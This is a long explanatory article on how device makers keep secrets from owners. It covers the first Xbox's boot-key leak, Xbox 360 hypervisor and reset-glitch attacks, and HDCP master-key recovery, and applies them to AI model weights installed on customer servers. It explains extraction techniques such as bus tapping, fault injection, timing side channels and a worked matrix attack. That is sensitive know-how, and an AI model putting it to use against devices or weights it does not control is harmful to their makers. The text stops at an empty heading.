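# Console and DRM security against device owners, and what it predicts for AI model weights on customer premises

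## How a device keeps secrets from the person who owns it

Security against device owners protects secrets that a manufacturer has to store in devices its customers own. Computer security usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the attacker, with physical access to the machine and no deadline. The best-known application is digital rights management (DRM), which restricts the copying of films, music and games.

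In *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, Andrew Huang (2002) estimated that Microsoft lost US$100 to 200 on every Xbox game console and had to sell about 20 games per console to recover the loss. The console therefore had to run only approved games, although its owner could benefit from running copied games or using it as a cheap computer. Similarly, a video player must hold the key that decrypts a film to show it, but the studio doesn't want the viewer to get the decrypted file. The same problem arises when an AI developer installs a closed model on customer premises, where the customer physically controls the servers. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the model. The developer can deliver the weights encrypted, but the server must decrypt them before it can run the model.

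This kind of protection can last for years. In a 2019 Microsoft talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen said that hackers had modified every console since the first Atari to allow piracy, except the Xbox One and PlayStation 4, which had then been on sale for almost six years. In 2026, about 12 years after the Xbox One's launch, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on its start-up code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

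### Keys and signatures

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key. Signing leaves the file readable and attaches a number that others can use to verify who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.

In the simplest form of encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a device that has to decrypt contains the whole secret. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the private key, but can't practically work out the private key. A manufacturer keeps its private key, called the signing key, at headquarters and puts only the public key into its products, so an owner who takes one apart finds nothing that would help forge the manufacturer's signature.

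How much the maker has to hide depends on its goal. Signatures are enough in principle to control which programs run on a console, and the console doesn't need to contain any secret. But to keep a film or a model confidential, the device must hold a decryption key, and using key pairs doesn't avoid this. The first Xbox relied on a secret key where a signature would have worked. Every console contained the same key, so extracting it from one was enough for all of them. Huang recommended signatures instead, but added that they would not stop an owner from reading data as it passed between the chips.

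Many schemes give each device its own secret, called a device key, which proves to others that the device is genuine. Some schemes derive all their device keys from a single master key, and anyone who learns it can make device keys at will.

### From power-on to a running program

A signature check is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it, so that program must be checked too. The checking starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the factory fixes in the silicon and nobody can update afterwards. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* gives an example. An iPhone's boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the next program, iBoot, which then verifies and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. This kind of sequence, in which each stage checks the next before running it, is called a chain of trust. It starts from the root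 of trust, the part of the chip that everything else relies on and nothing else checks.

Signatures do not expire, so an owner could reinstall last year's software and reopen the security hole that this year's update closed. Many chips therefore contain one-time fuses. Android Authority reported in January 2026 that when the owner of a OnePlus phone installs a new security version, a voltage spike permanently blows a microscopic fuse inside the processor. The start-up code can then reject any software older than the fuses allow.

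Once the device is running, its maker still has to limit the damage from faults in a large operating system. A hypervisor is a small program that runs beneath the operating system and limits what it may do, so that a bug in a game does not give an attacker control of the whole console. On a server, the hypervisor usually belongs to the operator. In ordinary set-ups it can read and write all the memory of the programs above it, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the firm Confidential.ai. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode meant to hide running code and data from that operator. In AMD's version, a separate small processor on the same chip generates a key for each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others). The memory controller encrypts everything that leaves the chip, and the hypervisor never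 receives the key.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check whether such protection is in place. At launch, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a statement containing it with an attestation key, which in AMD's design is derived from fuses set at the factory. The distant party verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificates. An AI developer could withhold the key to its weights until a customer's server produced a satisfactory statement. But anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign the same statement for a machine with no protection. Even a genuine statement only identifies the software that the chip loaded, which could still contain a back door.

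### The owner's four routes

An owner can look for a bug in the software, read the signals that pass between the chips, disturb a chip until it malfunctions, or open the chip itself. These attacks differ in price and in whether the maker can prevent them on devices it has already sold.

Exploiting a software bug takes labour and little else. A method that works on one device usually works on every other device with the same software, and its discoverer can share it over the internet. Software bugs are also the easiest weakness to fix, since the maker can sign and distribute a corrected version. Some Xbox 360 owners fitted an extra chip to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, and the chips stopped working once Microsoft fixed the flaw, according to a survey of circuit-board attacks by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, *SoK* (2025). However, an update cannot fix a bug in the boot ROM or make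 a leaked secret safe again. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root seed of the attestation keys from a generation of AMD server chips. The seed is stored in fuses, so a firmware update does not change it.

Reading a circuit board takes physical access and modest equipment, such as soldering irons and stereoscopes. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Huang estimated that a purpose-built board for tapping the Xbox connection that carried the secret key would cost $50 to $100. Server memory plugs into sockets, so an attacker can place a device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter the traffic. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), researchers used an interposer in 2025 to extract attestation keys from current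 TEEs with equipment that cost under $1,000. The memory traffic was encrypted, but they exploited the fact that the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted output. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so an update won't be enough. Huang also noted that encrypting every connection in a new design has drawbacks in power, reliability and speed.

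Those researchers used a side channel, which is information that leaks through power use, timing or bus traffic rather than the intended output. The Xbox 360 had a simpler one in a routine that compared a secret value with the attacker's guess byte by byte and stopped at the first mismatch, so the time it took showed how much of the guess was right. A maker can fix this kind of leak in any program it can still update, but leaks through power use are harder to remove. Harrison and colleagues advise designers to change keys often and to prevent attackers from triggering thousands of operations with the same long-lived key.

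Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs a chip's power, clock or reset so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) explains that signals take longer to cross some paths on a chip than others, so a clock pulse that is too short, or a brief dip in voltage, affects only some transistors and the processor executes a wrong instruction. If the correct instruction would have rejected unapproved software, that software now runs. Most of the effort goes into repetition. The attack on the Xbox One needed two such faults, each of which succeeded about one time in a hundred, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000 attempts. Semiconductor Engineering reports that finding workable timings took millions of trial runs.

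Makers respond to glitching with random delays and repeated checks, which they can add to any code they can still update. They also filter the power and reset lines, which requires a new chip. The Xbox One's boot ROM already had random delays. Sensors that halt the chip when the clock signal is abnormal can trigger false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors whose detector raised so many at power-up that the card's operating system no longer used it.

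Opening the chip is the most expensive way to get at its secrets, though in 1996 it was cheaper than smartcard buyers supposed. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a smartcard's working chip with US$30 of pharmacy supplies. Machines that cut and rejoin the wiring inside a chip cost several million dollars, but pay-TV pirates could rent time on them. A Cambridge laboratory reconstructed Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks. Chips were simpler then. A modern one may contain more than a billion transistors, and Harrison and colleagues consider finding the right ones far more work than tracing a circuit board. They report that Microsoft disregarded this attack when it designed the Xbox One because opening a chip costs more than several video games. That reasoning does not apply to secrets worth more than the cost of the attack.

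An update cannot close an attack route through the chip's hardware. The maker's remaining option is revocation, which means refusing service to keys or devices known to be compromised. Revocation helps only if each device has its own key and still needs the maker's service.

### Unsupervised access

Anderson and Kuhn, writing about smartcards and bank equipment, thought the critical question in every case was whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks used a security module that a service engineer could have disabled on one visit and emptied of its keys on the next. This did not worry the banks, because they kept the module under observation in a computer room and controlled the engineer's visits. Pay-TV companies have no such control, because their cards are kept in the homes of customers who may be trying to break them.

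They supported the warning with a demonstration. The Dallas DS5002FP was a processor that encrypted all traffic to its external memory, much as a server TEE does today, and a European signals agency had called its series the most secure on general sale. Kuhn fed the processor scrambled instructions, watched what each one made it do, and built up a table of the encryption until he could make the chip output its own memory. The work took him less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary personal computer and about $300 of parts. The encryption was weak because it was designed to handle one byte at a time, which left few possibilities to try.

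Anderson and Kuhn used an IBM scheme that sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Kuhn counted as a clever outsider. They were even more pessimistic about defending against funded organisations. After reading a draft, a senior official of a military agency told them that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The only packages they knew of that were designed to withstand such an opponent without supervision were sensors for verifying arms treaties. Engineers put one type in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, and inspectors also made random visits.

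The makers of server TEEs accept the same limit. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's design trusts whoever physically houses the machine not to attack the silicon. In a public cloud, that party is a large company with guarded buildings and many other customers to lose, but on customer premises it is the customer. *Attestable Audit* concludes that such a machine belongs with a neutral host that has no reason to cheat, which an installation at the customer's site does not have.

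### Why one extraction can be enough

The high cost of an attack protects a secret less well when one success serves everybody. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002), written at Microsoft, made this argument about music, films and software. It assumed that some fraction of users will always obtain a widely distributed object in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it if that is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them. The average owner's skill therefore hardly matters, because one expert can supply the rest. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology-policy blog, called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model, in which copy prevention has to be perfect to work at all. The more common name is "break once, run everywhere", meaning that one successful extraction frees the protected content for everybody.

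Biddle and colleagues also considered whether methods of attack spread, calling a system weak if what an attacker learns from breaking one device opens all the others, and strong if it does not. Their example of a weak system was the scrambling on DVDs, since the code that defeated it circulated on websites and even on T-shirts. Separate device keys make a system stronger in this sense, but they do less to protect the content. If a thousand players can show the same film, an attacker who breaks any one of them can copy it.

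The argument covers only "widely distributed" goods, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. Under the argument, goods sold to corporations are less exposed because corporations mostly try to stay within the law, and even weak protection is highly effective where people can copy only within small, isolated groups. Model weights on the servers of a few dozen known companies fit the theory poorly in these respects, but they fit it well in that a single stolen copy of the weights is the complete model.

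Biddle and colleagues also gave an early estimate of how long DRM systems typically held, which was "months to years". But most of what those systems protected was of little interest and was available elsewhere without protection. The one system that protected valuable content, on DVDs, was broken very soon after storage and bandwidth made it practical to share films.

### Public breaks and permanent breaks

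Measuring how long a protection held requires an event that marks its end. A public break is the first published attack that lets an owner run unapproved code or read the protected secret. A permanent break is one that the maker cannot repair on devices already sold. A software bug that an update later fixes can be a public break but not a permanent one. On the Xbox One, for example, Microsoft could replace every layer of software except the boot ROM, so an exploit against one version did not carry over to the next, according to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). The 2026 attack broke the boot ROM, and on early consoles it is permanent.

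A protection may fail years before anyone publishes a break, because people who find breaks sometimes keep them private. Anderson and Kuhn heard from unnamed sources they considered reliable that at least one American chip maker reverse engineered the Clipper chip, the US government's encryption chip, shortly after its launch. Some of the people who attacked the first Xbox held back methods that depended on Microsoft's key because they feared the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against circumventing copy protection. Huang called that law a significant psychological threat to researchers, and deleted the captured data from his own slides before distributing them. A funded organisation that extracts a secret for its own use has no reason to publish.

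## The first Xbox and the Xbox 360, 2001 to 2011

Microsoft launched the Xbox in late 2001 and saved development time by building it from PC parts. It had an Intel processor of the Pentium III family, a PC-style circuit board and a simplified version of Windows 2000. The Xbox 360 followed in 2005 with a custom IBM processor. Starting again with new chips let Microsoft address the first console's security failures almost one by one.

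### A secret in 512 bytes

When an Intel processor starts, it runs whatever code it finds at a fixed memory address. In a PC, that address leads to a flash chip, which an owner can rewrite or replace. Microsoft needed a boot ROM instead, and it would have been safest inside the processor, where no wire on the circuit board would carry its contents. But a custom processor would have cost far more than a standard one, so Microsoft put the boot ROM in the southbridge, the support chip that connects devices such as the disk drive, which it was already having custom-made. The processor then had to fetch the boot code across the board at every start. According to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005), the developers thought nobody could read such a fast connection. Michael Steil heard this from a former Microsoft employee. He belonged to the Xbox Linux Project,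 a group that wanted to use the console as a cheap computer.

The boot ROM, in the southbridge chip, held only 512 bytes, too few for a signature check. Instead it contained a 128-bit secret key, identical in every console, which it used to decrypt the next program from the flash chip. If the last four bytes of the result matched a fixed number, the processor ran the program, which decrypted the operating system's kernel. The kernel then checked Microsoft's signature on each game. The signing key therefore protected only this last step, and every earlier step depended on keeping the key in the boot ROM secret.

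### Reading the key off the bus

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, began by copying the contents of the flash chip. They included what looked like start-up code, but its decryption routine produced only noise. When he overwrote the code, the Xbox still started as usual, so the processor had to be getting its first instructions from somewhere else. Huang thought the useless code was a decoy. According to Steil, it was an old version of the boot ROM that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident. If the tools had included the current version, anyone could have copied the key from the flash chip.

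Huang set out his options in a memo dated 26 May 2002. Opening the southbridge would have meant stripping six or seven metal layers and finding an electron microscope. Main memory had 128 data lines, and the key might never go there. The processor's bus had at least 64. The connection between the southbridge and its neighbouring chip had only ten signals, which ran across the board in parallel lines, some of them labelled. A commercial analyser for this type of connection cost more than $25,000 and needed an expensive instrument to drive it.

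Huang designed his own small circuit board with contacts that matched the spacing of the lines, soldered it to the Xbox and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip. The board cost $33 to manufacture. He put the total at around $50 per board and three weeks of spare time, including five days waiting for the manufacturer. The full cost was a little higher, because he recorded the traffic with a board he had already built for his thesis and, as Steil points out, he could use MIT's hardware laboratory.

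The recording contained the data but not the addresses, so he couldn't tell where in the boot code the key began. He tried each 16-byte stretch as the key until the decrypted output stopped looking random.

Because all consoles shared the key, anyone who had it could encrypt a replacement start-up program that every Xbox would run. Microsoft could not send out a new key because the old one was part of the silicon, and Huang noted that changing it would be expensive, given the cost and lead time of new chip masks. The factory had also left test points on the back of the board for every pin of the flash chip, which made the chip easy to reprogram. Huang's memo publicly broke the console's security about half a year after the launch, and the break was permanent for consoles already sold.

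The check on the decrypted program also failed to detect changes made in the middle of it. Microsoft used a cipher called RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so altering a byte there changed only that byte of the result, and the last four bytes still matched. The old code in the flash chip used a different cipher, RC5, with which a change would have spread to the end. Steil infers that Microsoft swapped the ciphers without understanding the difference. It is an easy mistake to make, and Huang's slides from August 2002 also claim that a change would corrupt everything after it.

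### Modchips and ways around the key

Once the key was known, companies began selling modchips, small add-on circuits that make a console start from altered code. The first ones needed 31 soldered wires. Then hackers noticed that an Xbox with a missing flash chip reads its start-up code through another connector, which the factory used to program blank consoles. Modchips that used this connector needed only nine wires, and some used spring-loaded pins instead of solder, so an owner without Huang's skill could fit one within minutes. The altered kernels accepted copied discs and larger hard disks, and other groups wrote menus for copying games to the disk.

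The Xbox Linux Project did not want Microsoft's key in its free software, so its members looked for a way past the boot ROM without it. They found several in the code that set up the memory. Steil says Microsoft had bought cheap memory chips, including some that were unstable at full speed, so each console had to test its memory and slow it down if necessary. That code did not fit into the 512-byte boot ROM either, so Microsoft put it in the flash chip, unencrypted and unchecked, and gave the boot ROM a small interpreter that ran the instructions and blocked dangerous ones. One check blocked only a single exact address, but the hardware ignored some of the address bits, so other addresses had the same effect.

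A hacker called visor found another way to break the Xbox's security. If the check on the next program failed, the boot ROM was supposed to hide itself and halt the processor. Microsoft tried to do both by letting the processor run off the end of its address space, expecting this to cause a fault. AMD processors do fault there, but Intel processors continue from address zero. Microsoft had designed the console around AMD parts and switched when Intel offered a lower price, apparently without retesting this behavior. visor used the unchecked set-up instructions to place a command at address zero, then made the check fail on purpose so that the processor would run that command.

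### The revision

Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished southbridge chips and made new ones with a different key and an additional check. Hackers called the consoles with the new chips version 1.1. Members of the Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot ROM within two weeks of the consoles' appearance and within days of getting hold of one. This time they grounded a pin on the Intel processor instead of tapping a bus. Intel's processors still had this pin to imitate the memory addressing of early PCs, and grounding it changed the address at which the Xbox started. The processor then took its first instructions from the flash chip while the hidden ROM was still readable.

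The new check used the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), presumably because it was small enough. Bruce Schneier had warned against this use of TEA in a standard textbook, because flipping certain pairs of bits leaves the result unchanged. Hackers used this flaw to redirect one instruction. visor's method also still worked, because Microsoft had finished the new chip before the method became known. Harrison and colleagues add that the key still crossed the board, so anyone could have read it as Huang did. Microsoft decided that replacing the southbridge again would cost too much. In the last version of the console, it replaced the flash chip with one that nobody could rewrite, but the southbridge still accepted an outside chip, so modchips still worked.

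From 2003, owners could also break the console's security with software alone. All Xbox games ran with kernel privileges, probably for speed, and several mishandled saved games with an overlong player name. An owner could take control of the machine by loading a doctored saved game from a USB stick. The Xbox Linux Project had this working in January 2003 and offered to keep it secret if Microsoft provided a way to run Linux. Microsoft did not respond, and the group published the method in July. It then found that the console's main menu program verified all its data files except two fonts, and that a doctored font gave control every time the console started.

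Microsoft fixed the menu program, but owners reinstalled the old version. Microsoft then blocked the old version, so owners used a second program with the same fault. After Microsoft blocked that one, they turned to a third, which Microsoft could not block because the discs of its online games depended on it.

Steil sorts the seventeen mistakes in his title into design, implementation and policy. Microsoft made several of them to save money, such as putting the boot ROM in the southbridge, using unreliable memory and deciding against a second revision. He also blames Microsoft for using one protection against Linux users, amateur developers and pirates, who had little in common but built on each other's results. The PlayStation 2, on which Sony officially supported Linux, held out longer, though Steil concedes that the Xbox may simply have had the weakest protection of its generation. He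 was one of the attackers and had a grievance about Microsoft's silence, so his policy advice deserves some caution. His technical account has held up better. Harrison and colleagues, reviewing the same breaks twenty years later, also trace them to implementation errors and bad trade-offs between cost and security, although they rely on him for many of the details.

### What Microsoft changed for the Xbox 360

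*Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, a console researcher's post on the icode4.coffee blog, describes the console's new security design in detail. Most of the design's features correspond to an earlier failure.

| Failure on the first Xbox | Feature of the Xbox 360 |
|---|---|
| The boot code and key crossed the circuit board | Boot ROM inside the processor |
| 512 bytes left no room for a signature check | 32 KB of boot ROM, which checks a signature on the next program |
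| Every console had the same key | A separate device key for each console, held in fuses |
| Owners reinstalled old software with known holes | Fuses that mark old versions as revoked |
| Games had full control of the machine | A hypervisor beneath the kernel and the games |
| Attackers could read and alter data between the chips | Encrypted memory, partly with an integrity check |

The processor encrypted code before writing it to the memory chips, using new random keys at each start. The encryption also depended on the memory address, so encrypted data copied to another address decrypted to nonsense. For code, the scheme added a number that changed each time the hypervisor reused the same piece of memory. This reduced the kind of repetition that researchers exploited in 2025 when they attacked server chips with interposers.

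Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from scrambling memory and seeing what happens. To detect that, the processor kept checksums in its own internal memory. Each 2-byte checksum covered 128 bytes, so the 64 KB of internal memory could hold checksums for only 4 MB of the console's 512 MB. Microsoft therefore reserved them for the hypervisor and its data. It encrypted kernel and game code without checksums and left much of the game data unencrypted. *Protection of heterogeneous architectures on FPGAs*, a 2016 paper on hardware firewalls, explains that the graphics chip needed direct access to that data.

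The hypervisor occupied only 256 KB. It alone could make memory executable, it did so only after checking Microsoft's signature, and it never allowed memory to be writable and executable at once. An overlong player name might still crash a game, but it could no longer make the console run new code. The hypervisor also treated the disc drive, the hard disk and everything else outside the processor as untrustworthy.

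### Copied games on an intact console

Pirates got past all this without touching the console's processor. They wanted to play exact copies of games that Microsoft had already signed, and these passed the signature check, so they only had to defeat a separate test of whether the disc was an original. The hypervisor prepared a challenge, and the drive examined the disc and replied over a connection encrypted with a key shared only by that drive and console. But the drive had a small processor with its own firmware, and the console relied entirely on that firmware for information about the disc.

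In 2006 hackers released altered drive firmware that reported copied discs as originals. Harrison and colleagues trace this to two omissions in an early drive, which stored its key unencrypted in a separate chip and did not verify its own firmware. An attacker could copy the key, load new firmware and pair the drive with the console again. The same method worked each time, but because each console had its own key, every owner had to open the machine and extract the key, or pay someone to do so.

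Microsoft responded with new drive models. One encrypted its key and checked its firmware, but anyone could reprogram it in a factory mode. Others would output their keys if their trays were half-open when the power went off. On another model, Microsoft disabled rewriting with a wire inside the chip's package, but attackers drilled in and cut it. The last model verified its firmware and did not leak its key in this way. Microsoft paired it with a processor from which even the 2011 glitching attack could not extract the drive key. Piracy continued on consoles with earlier drives.

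Microsoft lost game sales, but none of this counts as a public break in the sense used here, because the console ran only approved code throughout.

### One wrong instruction in the hypervisor

The public break of the hypervisor came in 2007. Programs above the hypervisor request its services through system calls, each identified by a number. The hypervisor checks that the number is in range, looks up the matching function in a table and runs it. icode4.coffee compared the code before and after the fault appeared. The check on the upper limit examined only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number, so an attacker could put a valid number in the lower half and anything in the upper half. This did no harm in early versions because a later instruction discarded the upper half, but the version of about October 2006 used a different instruction that kept it. icode4.coffee suggests that Microsoft probably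 did not change the source code, and that the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, made the substitution as an optimisation.

The consequences were severe because the upper bits of a memory address also determined whether an access went through encryption and integrity checks. By choosing those bits, an attacker could make the hypervisor read its function's address from unprotected memory, where the attacker had already written one among the game data. The hypervisor then ran the attacker's code with full control of the machine. The first version used a doctored data file for the game *King Kong*, after which the attack is named.

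The bug existed in system software versions 4532 and 4548, and Microsoft removed it with an update. The update protected a console only if its owner could not return to an older version, which the fuses were supposed to prevent. The software in the flash chip carried an authentication code, computed with a secret, that tied it to a particular fuse setting, so an owner who wanted an older version had to produce a valid code without knowing the secret. Attackers found the code by exploiting the byte-by-byte comparison described earlier. Blindly guessing a 16-byte code, for example, could take up to 256 to the power of 16 attempts, but someone who can confirm each byte separately needs at most 16 × 256, or 4,096. Harrison and colleagues report that a small circuit attached to the board found the code within a day and returned the console to a vulnerable version.

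### The bug comes back in 2009

In 2009 hackers found a way to run the attack without loading *King Kong* at each start. The Xbox 360 has a second, very small processor, the system management controller, which runs all the time and handles the power button and the fans. Microsoft stored the controller's firmware in the flash chip without a signature check. The graphics chip also had an active JTAG test port that could write to memory. Attackers altered the firmware to write the old attack data to memory through this port once the kernel had started.

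The vulnerability was still the one from 2006, so *SMC Hack*, a set of instructions from Free60, reuses the system update of October 2006. Free60 is a project that documents ways of running free software on the console. The instructions list four generations of circuit board, all older than the slimmer console that Microsoft introduced in 2010.

Microsoft closed the route with new start-up code that contains fingerprints of the two faulty versions and stops if it finds either. This protected consoles that received the update and those that shipped with the new code. The controller's firmware remained unsigned.

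### The reset glitch

By 2011 the known software routes into the Xbox 360 had closed. Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack*, written by the attack's discoverers, who called themselves GliGli and Tiros, reports that software approaches mostly did not work against the console and that later hypervisors had no flaw anyone knew how to use. The two turned to fault injection.

Each program in the console's chain of trust checks the next by comparing its fingerprint with a stored value. The attackers loaded an altered program, which would normally fail this check, and interfered with the comparison. The processor normally ran too fast for a cheap circuit to interfere at the right moment, so they first slowed it down. On the older consoles, they used a signal on the circuit board that switched off the clock multiplier, which cut the processor to 1/128 of its normal speed. To tell when the comparison began,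 they read the progress codes that the processor sent to its debugging outputs at each stage of start-up.

The attackers then sent a pulse down the processor's reset line. A normal reset signal restarts the processor, but this pulse lasted only 100 nanoseconds, according to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), and was too short for a full reset. The processor only partly reset and continued in a corrupted state. The fingerprint comparison then returned zero, which means "no differences", so the console accepted the wrong fingerprint and ran the altered program.

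Free60 gives an average success rate of 25% per try. At that rate an owner needs four tries on average and has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. A standard console stops trying after five failed starts, so the attackers altered the management controller's firmware so that it would keep restarting the console. Most of the older consoles started within 30 seconds, although Free60 warns that starting could take a few minutes. The discoverers noticed that the success rate seemed to vary with the fingerprint of the altered program, but did not explain why.

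This route avoided the hypervisor, since the attacker's code ran before the hypervisor had loaded and could replace it. It also exposed the device key, because the processor could read the key and so could code that controlled the processor. The success rate mattered so much to buyers because a player needs the glitch to work every time the console starts, whereas somebody who only wants to copy a key needs it to work once.

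### The slim consoles

The attackers could not find the slowdown signal on the slim consoles, so they slowed the processor through a separate clock chip instead. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, written by a hardware researcher who later improved the attack, gives the slowdown as a factor of about three. The attack became less reliable, and owners often waited several minutes for the console to start.

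These consoles also encrypted the program that the attackers wanted to replace, using a key derived from the console's own key. The attackers again exploited RC4, which combines each byte of the program with a byte of a key stream. Somebody who knows part of the original program can therefore recover that part of the key stream and use it to encrypt something else. The attackers guessed correctly that the program began with the same bytes as the version on older consoles, which they had in readable form. Those few bytes were enough to encrypt a tiny program that output the console's key.

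Free60 called the glitch attack on the slim consoles unpatchable. The glitch happened in the first program to run after the boot ROM. That program carried a valid Microsoft signature but did not check the revocation fuses. Microsoft could ship a better program, but it could not make existing consoles reject the old one, so an owner could always put it back. On older consoles, an update made the start-up code resemble the slim's, which blocked the original fast method but still let owners use a slower one.

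Hardware changes were eventually more effective. Microsoft built the clock chip into the southbridge and removed the wiring for the progress codes, but attackers found ways around both changes. Harrison and colleagues credit the final circuit board with stopping the attack. Its start-up code added random delays and repeated the checks, the processor filtered its reset line, and Microsoft switched off the progress codes instead of just hiding them. On the next console, attackers could not use the reset line, and Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes how Gaasedelen had to disturb the supply voltage instead.

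### The market for glitch chips

The reset glitch revived the modchip trade because it needed a fast programmable chip to time the pulse. GliGli said he developed the attack to run free software on hardware he had bought, not to promote piracy. He and his colleagues published how it worked, and manufacturers sold chips that used it.

According to Positive Labs, Team Xecuter sold a product that used the glitch to skip the fuse check and load the start-up code that Microsoft had blocked after 2009, which made the old hypervisor bug usable again. Another of its products restored the strong slowdown on the older consoles. Both lost to cheaper Chinese modchips. When the programmable chip in the original design ran out of stock, some manufacturers used the same chip in a different package, hid it under tape and stuck an imitation of the original on top so that customers would recognise it.

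For almost six years these products relied on the slower method. Later work by hobbyists removed the need for them. From 2021, after circuit diagrams surfaced showing where to find the missing slowdown signal on slim consoles, one hobbyist measured a slowdown of 640 times, and those consoles started almost instantly. The researcher at Positive Labs realised that at this speed the console's own management controller could send the pulse. The controller's firmware still had no signature check, as in 2009, so an owner could run the attack from the console's existing parts without buying a modchip.

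### A software exploit after almost twenty years

In 2025 a post on icode4.coffee described a new attack on the hypervisor that works through software alone. Every earlier hack had required owners to open the console. The post describes the hypervisor as one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has written, and the system call bug had been its only known exploit in nearly two decades, which supports that. Part of the explanation may be that few people were still looking for flaws. After 2011 an owner with a soldering iron could run anything on most Xbox 360s, so a software exploit mainly offered convenience.

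## HDCP and its master key, 2000 to 2012

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, gave each device its own key, as Microsoft did with the Xbox 360. But the licensing authority computed all the HDCP keys from one master key by simple addition, so anyone who extracted about forty of them could calculate the master key.

### What the scheme protects

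A Blu-ray player decrypts the film on the disc and sends the picture to the television uncompressed. Anyone who recorded that signal would have a perfect copy, whatever encryption the disc used. HDCP therefore encrypts the signal on the cable and lets the player check that the screen comes from a licensed manufacturer. DVDs and Blu-ray discs have separate encryption.

Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC licensed it to makers of players, set-top boxes, graphics cards and screens. Version 1.00 dates from 17 February 2000, according to the revision history in Digital Content Protection (2003). For each device, a licensee received a public number, which the device sends to any device it connects to, and a private vector, a list of secret numbers that serves as the device key. In return, the licensee paid fees and accepted restrictions on its products, such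 as a ban on designing devices for copying.

The authority could revoke a device by adding its public number to a list that players had to check. New discs and broadcasts would deliver the updated list, according to Cablefax's *the high def security crack*, a 2010 trade-press article.

### How two devices agree on a key

The public number has 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are ones. The private vector has 40 entries of 56 bits each, so the two together take up 285 bytes. The master key is a 40-by-40 matrix of 56-bit numbers. The specification did not explain how the authority computed private vectors from this matrix, but an anonymous text explained it when the master key appeared online in 2010.

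The authority makes a player's private vector by adding up the twenty rows of the matrix that correspond to the ones in the player's public number. For a screen, it does the same with columns. When the two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each adds up the twenty entries of its own private vector that correspond to the ones in the other's public number. They reach the same total because both have added the same 400 entries of the matrix, those where the player's rows cross the screen's columns. Each sum is reduced to its remainder after division by 2⁵⁶. If M is the matrix and p and s are the public numbers of the player and the screen, written as columns of zeros and ones, the shared key is K = pᵀMs mod 2⁵⁶.

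An eavesdropper on the cable sees both public numbers but cannot calculate K without one of the private vectors. The player confirms that the screen has the right key by sending it a random number and checking a 16-bit reply computed from that number and K.

A toy version can use a 3-by-3 matrix, public numbers with two ones among three digits, and remainders after division by 7.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
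|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

A player with the public number 110 receives the sum of rows 1 and 2, which is (6, 5, 4). A screen with the public number 011 receives the sum of columns 2 and 3, which is (6, 3, 7), or (6, 3, 0) after taking remainders. The player uses the screen's number to select its second and third entries and adds them to get 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The screen uses the player's number to select its first and second entries and adds them to get 6 + 3 = 9, which also leaves 2. The shared key is 2, and both devices have in effect added the matrix entries 5, 1, 0 and 3.

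### Working back to the matrix

Suppose an attacker opens three of these toy players and reads out their private vectors.

| Public number | Private vector | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | (6, 5, 4) | Row 1 + row 2 |
| 101 | (1, 0, 6) | Row 1 + row 3 |
| 011 | (3, 2, 1) | Row 2 + row 3 |

Adding the first two vectors and subtracting the third cancels rows 2 and 3 and leaves twice row 1, which is (4, 3, 2). Halving that gives (2, 5, 1), because an odd number needs an extra 7 before halving, so 3 becomes 10 and then 5. Subtracting row 1 from the first vector gives row 2, (4, 0, 3), and subtracting it from the second gives row 3, (6, 2, 5). The attacker now has the whole matrix and can make a valid key for any player or screen.

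The real scheme has forty unknown rows instead of three, and each player's key supplies one equation, so an attacker needs forty independent equations. The modulus is also even, so halving can have more than one answer. Several matrices therefore fit the same set of keys, but they all produce working device keys.

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explained the attack with a four-number example in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006). A reader, Matt Mastracci, noticed that one of Felten's four equations followed from the other three, so the puzzle could not be solved. Felten replaced the equation, and Mastracci wrote a short program, *hdcp conspiracy attack* (2006), that recovers the matrix from toy keys.

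### The 2001 cryptanalysis

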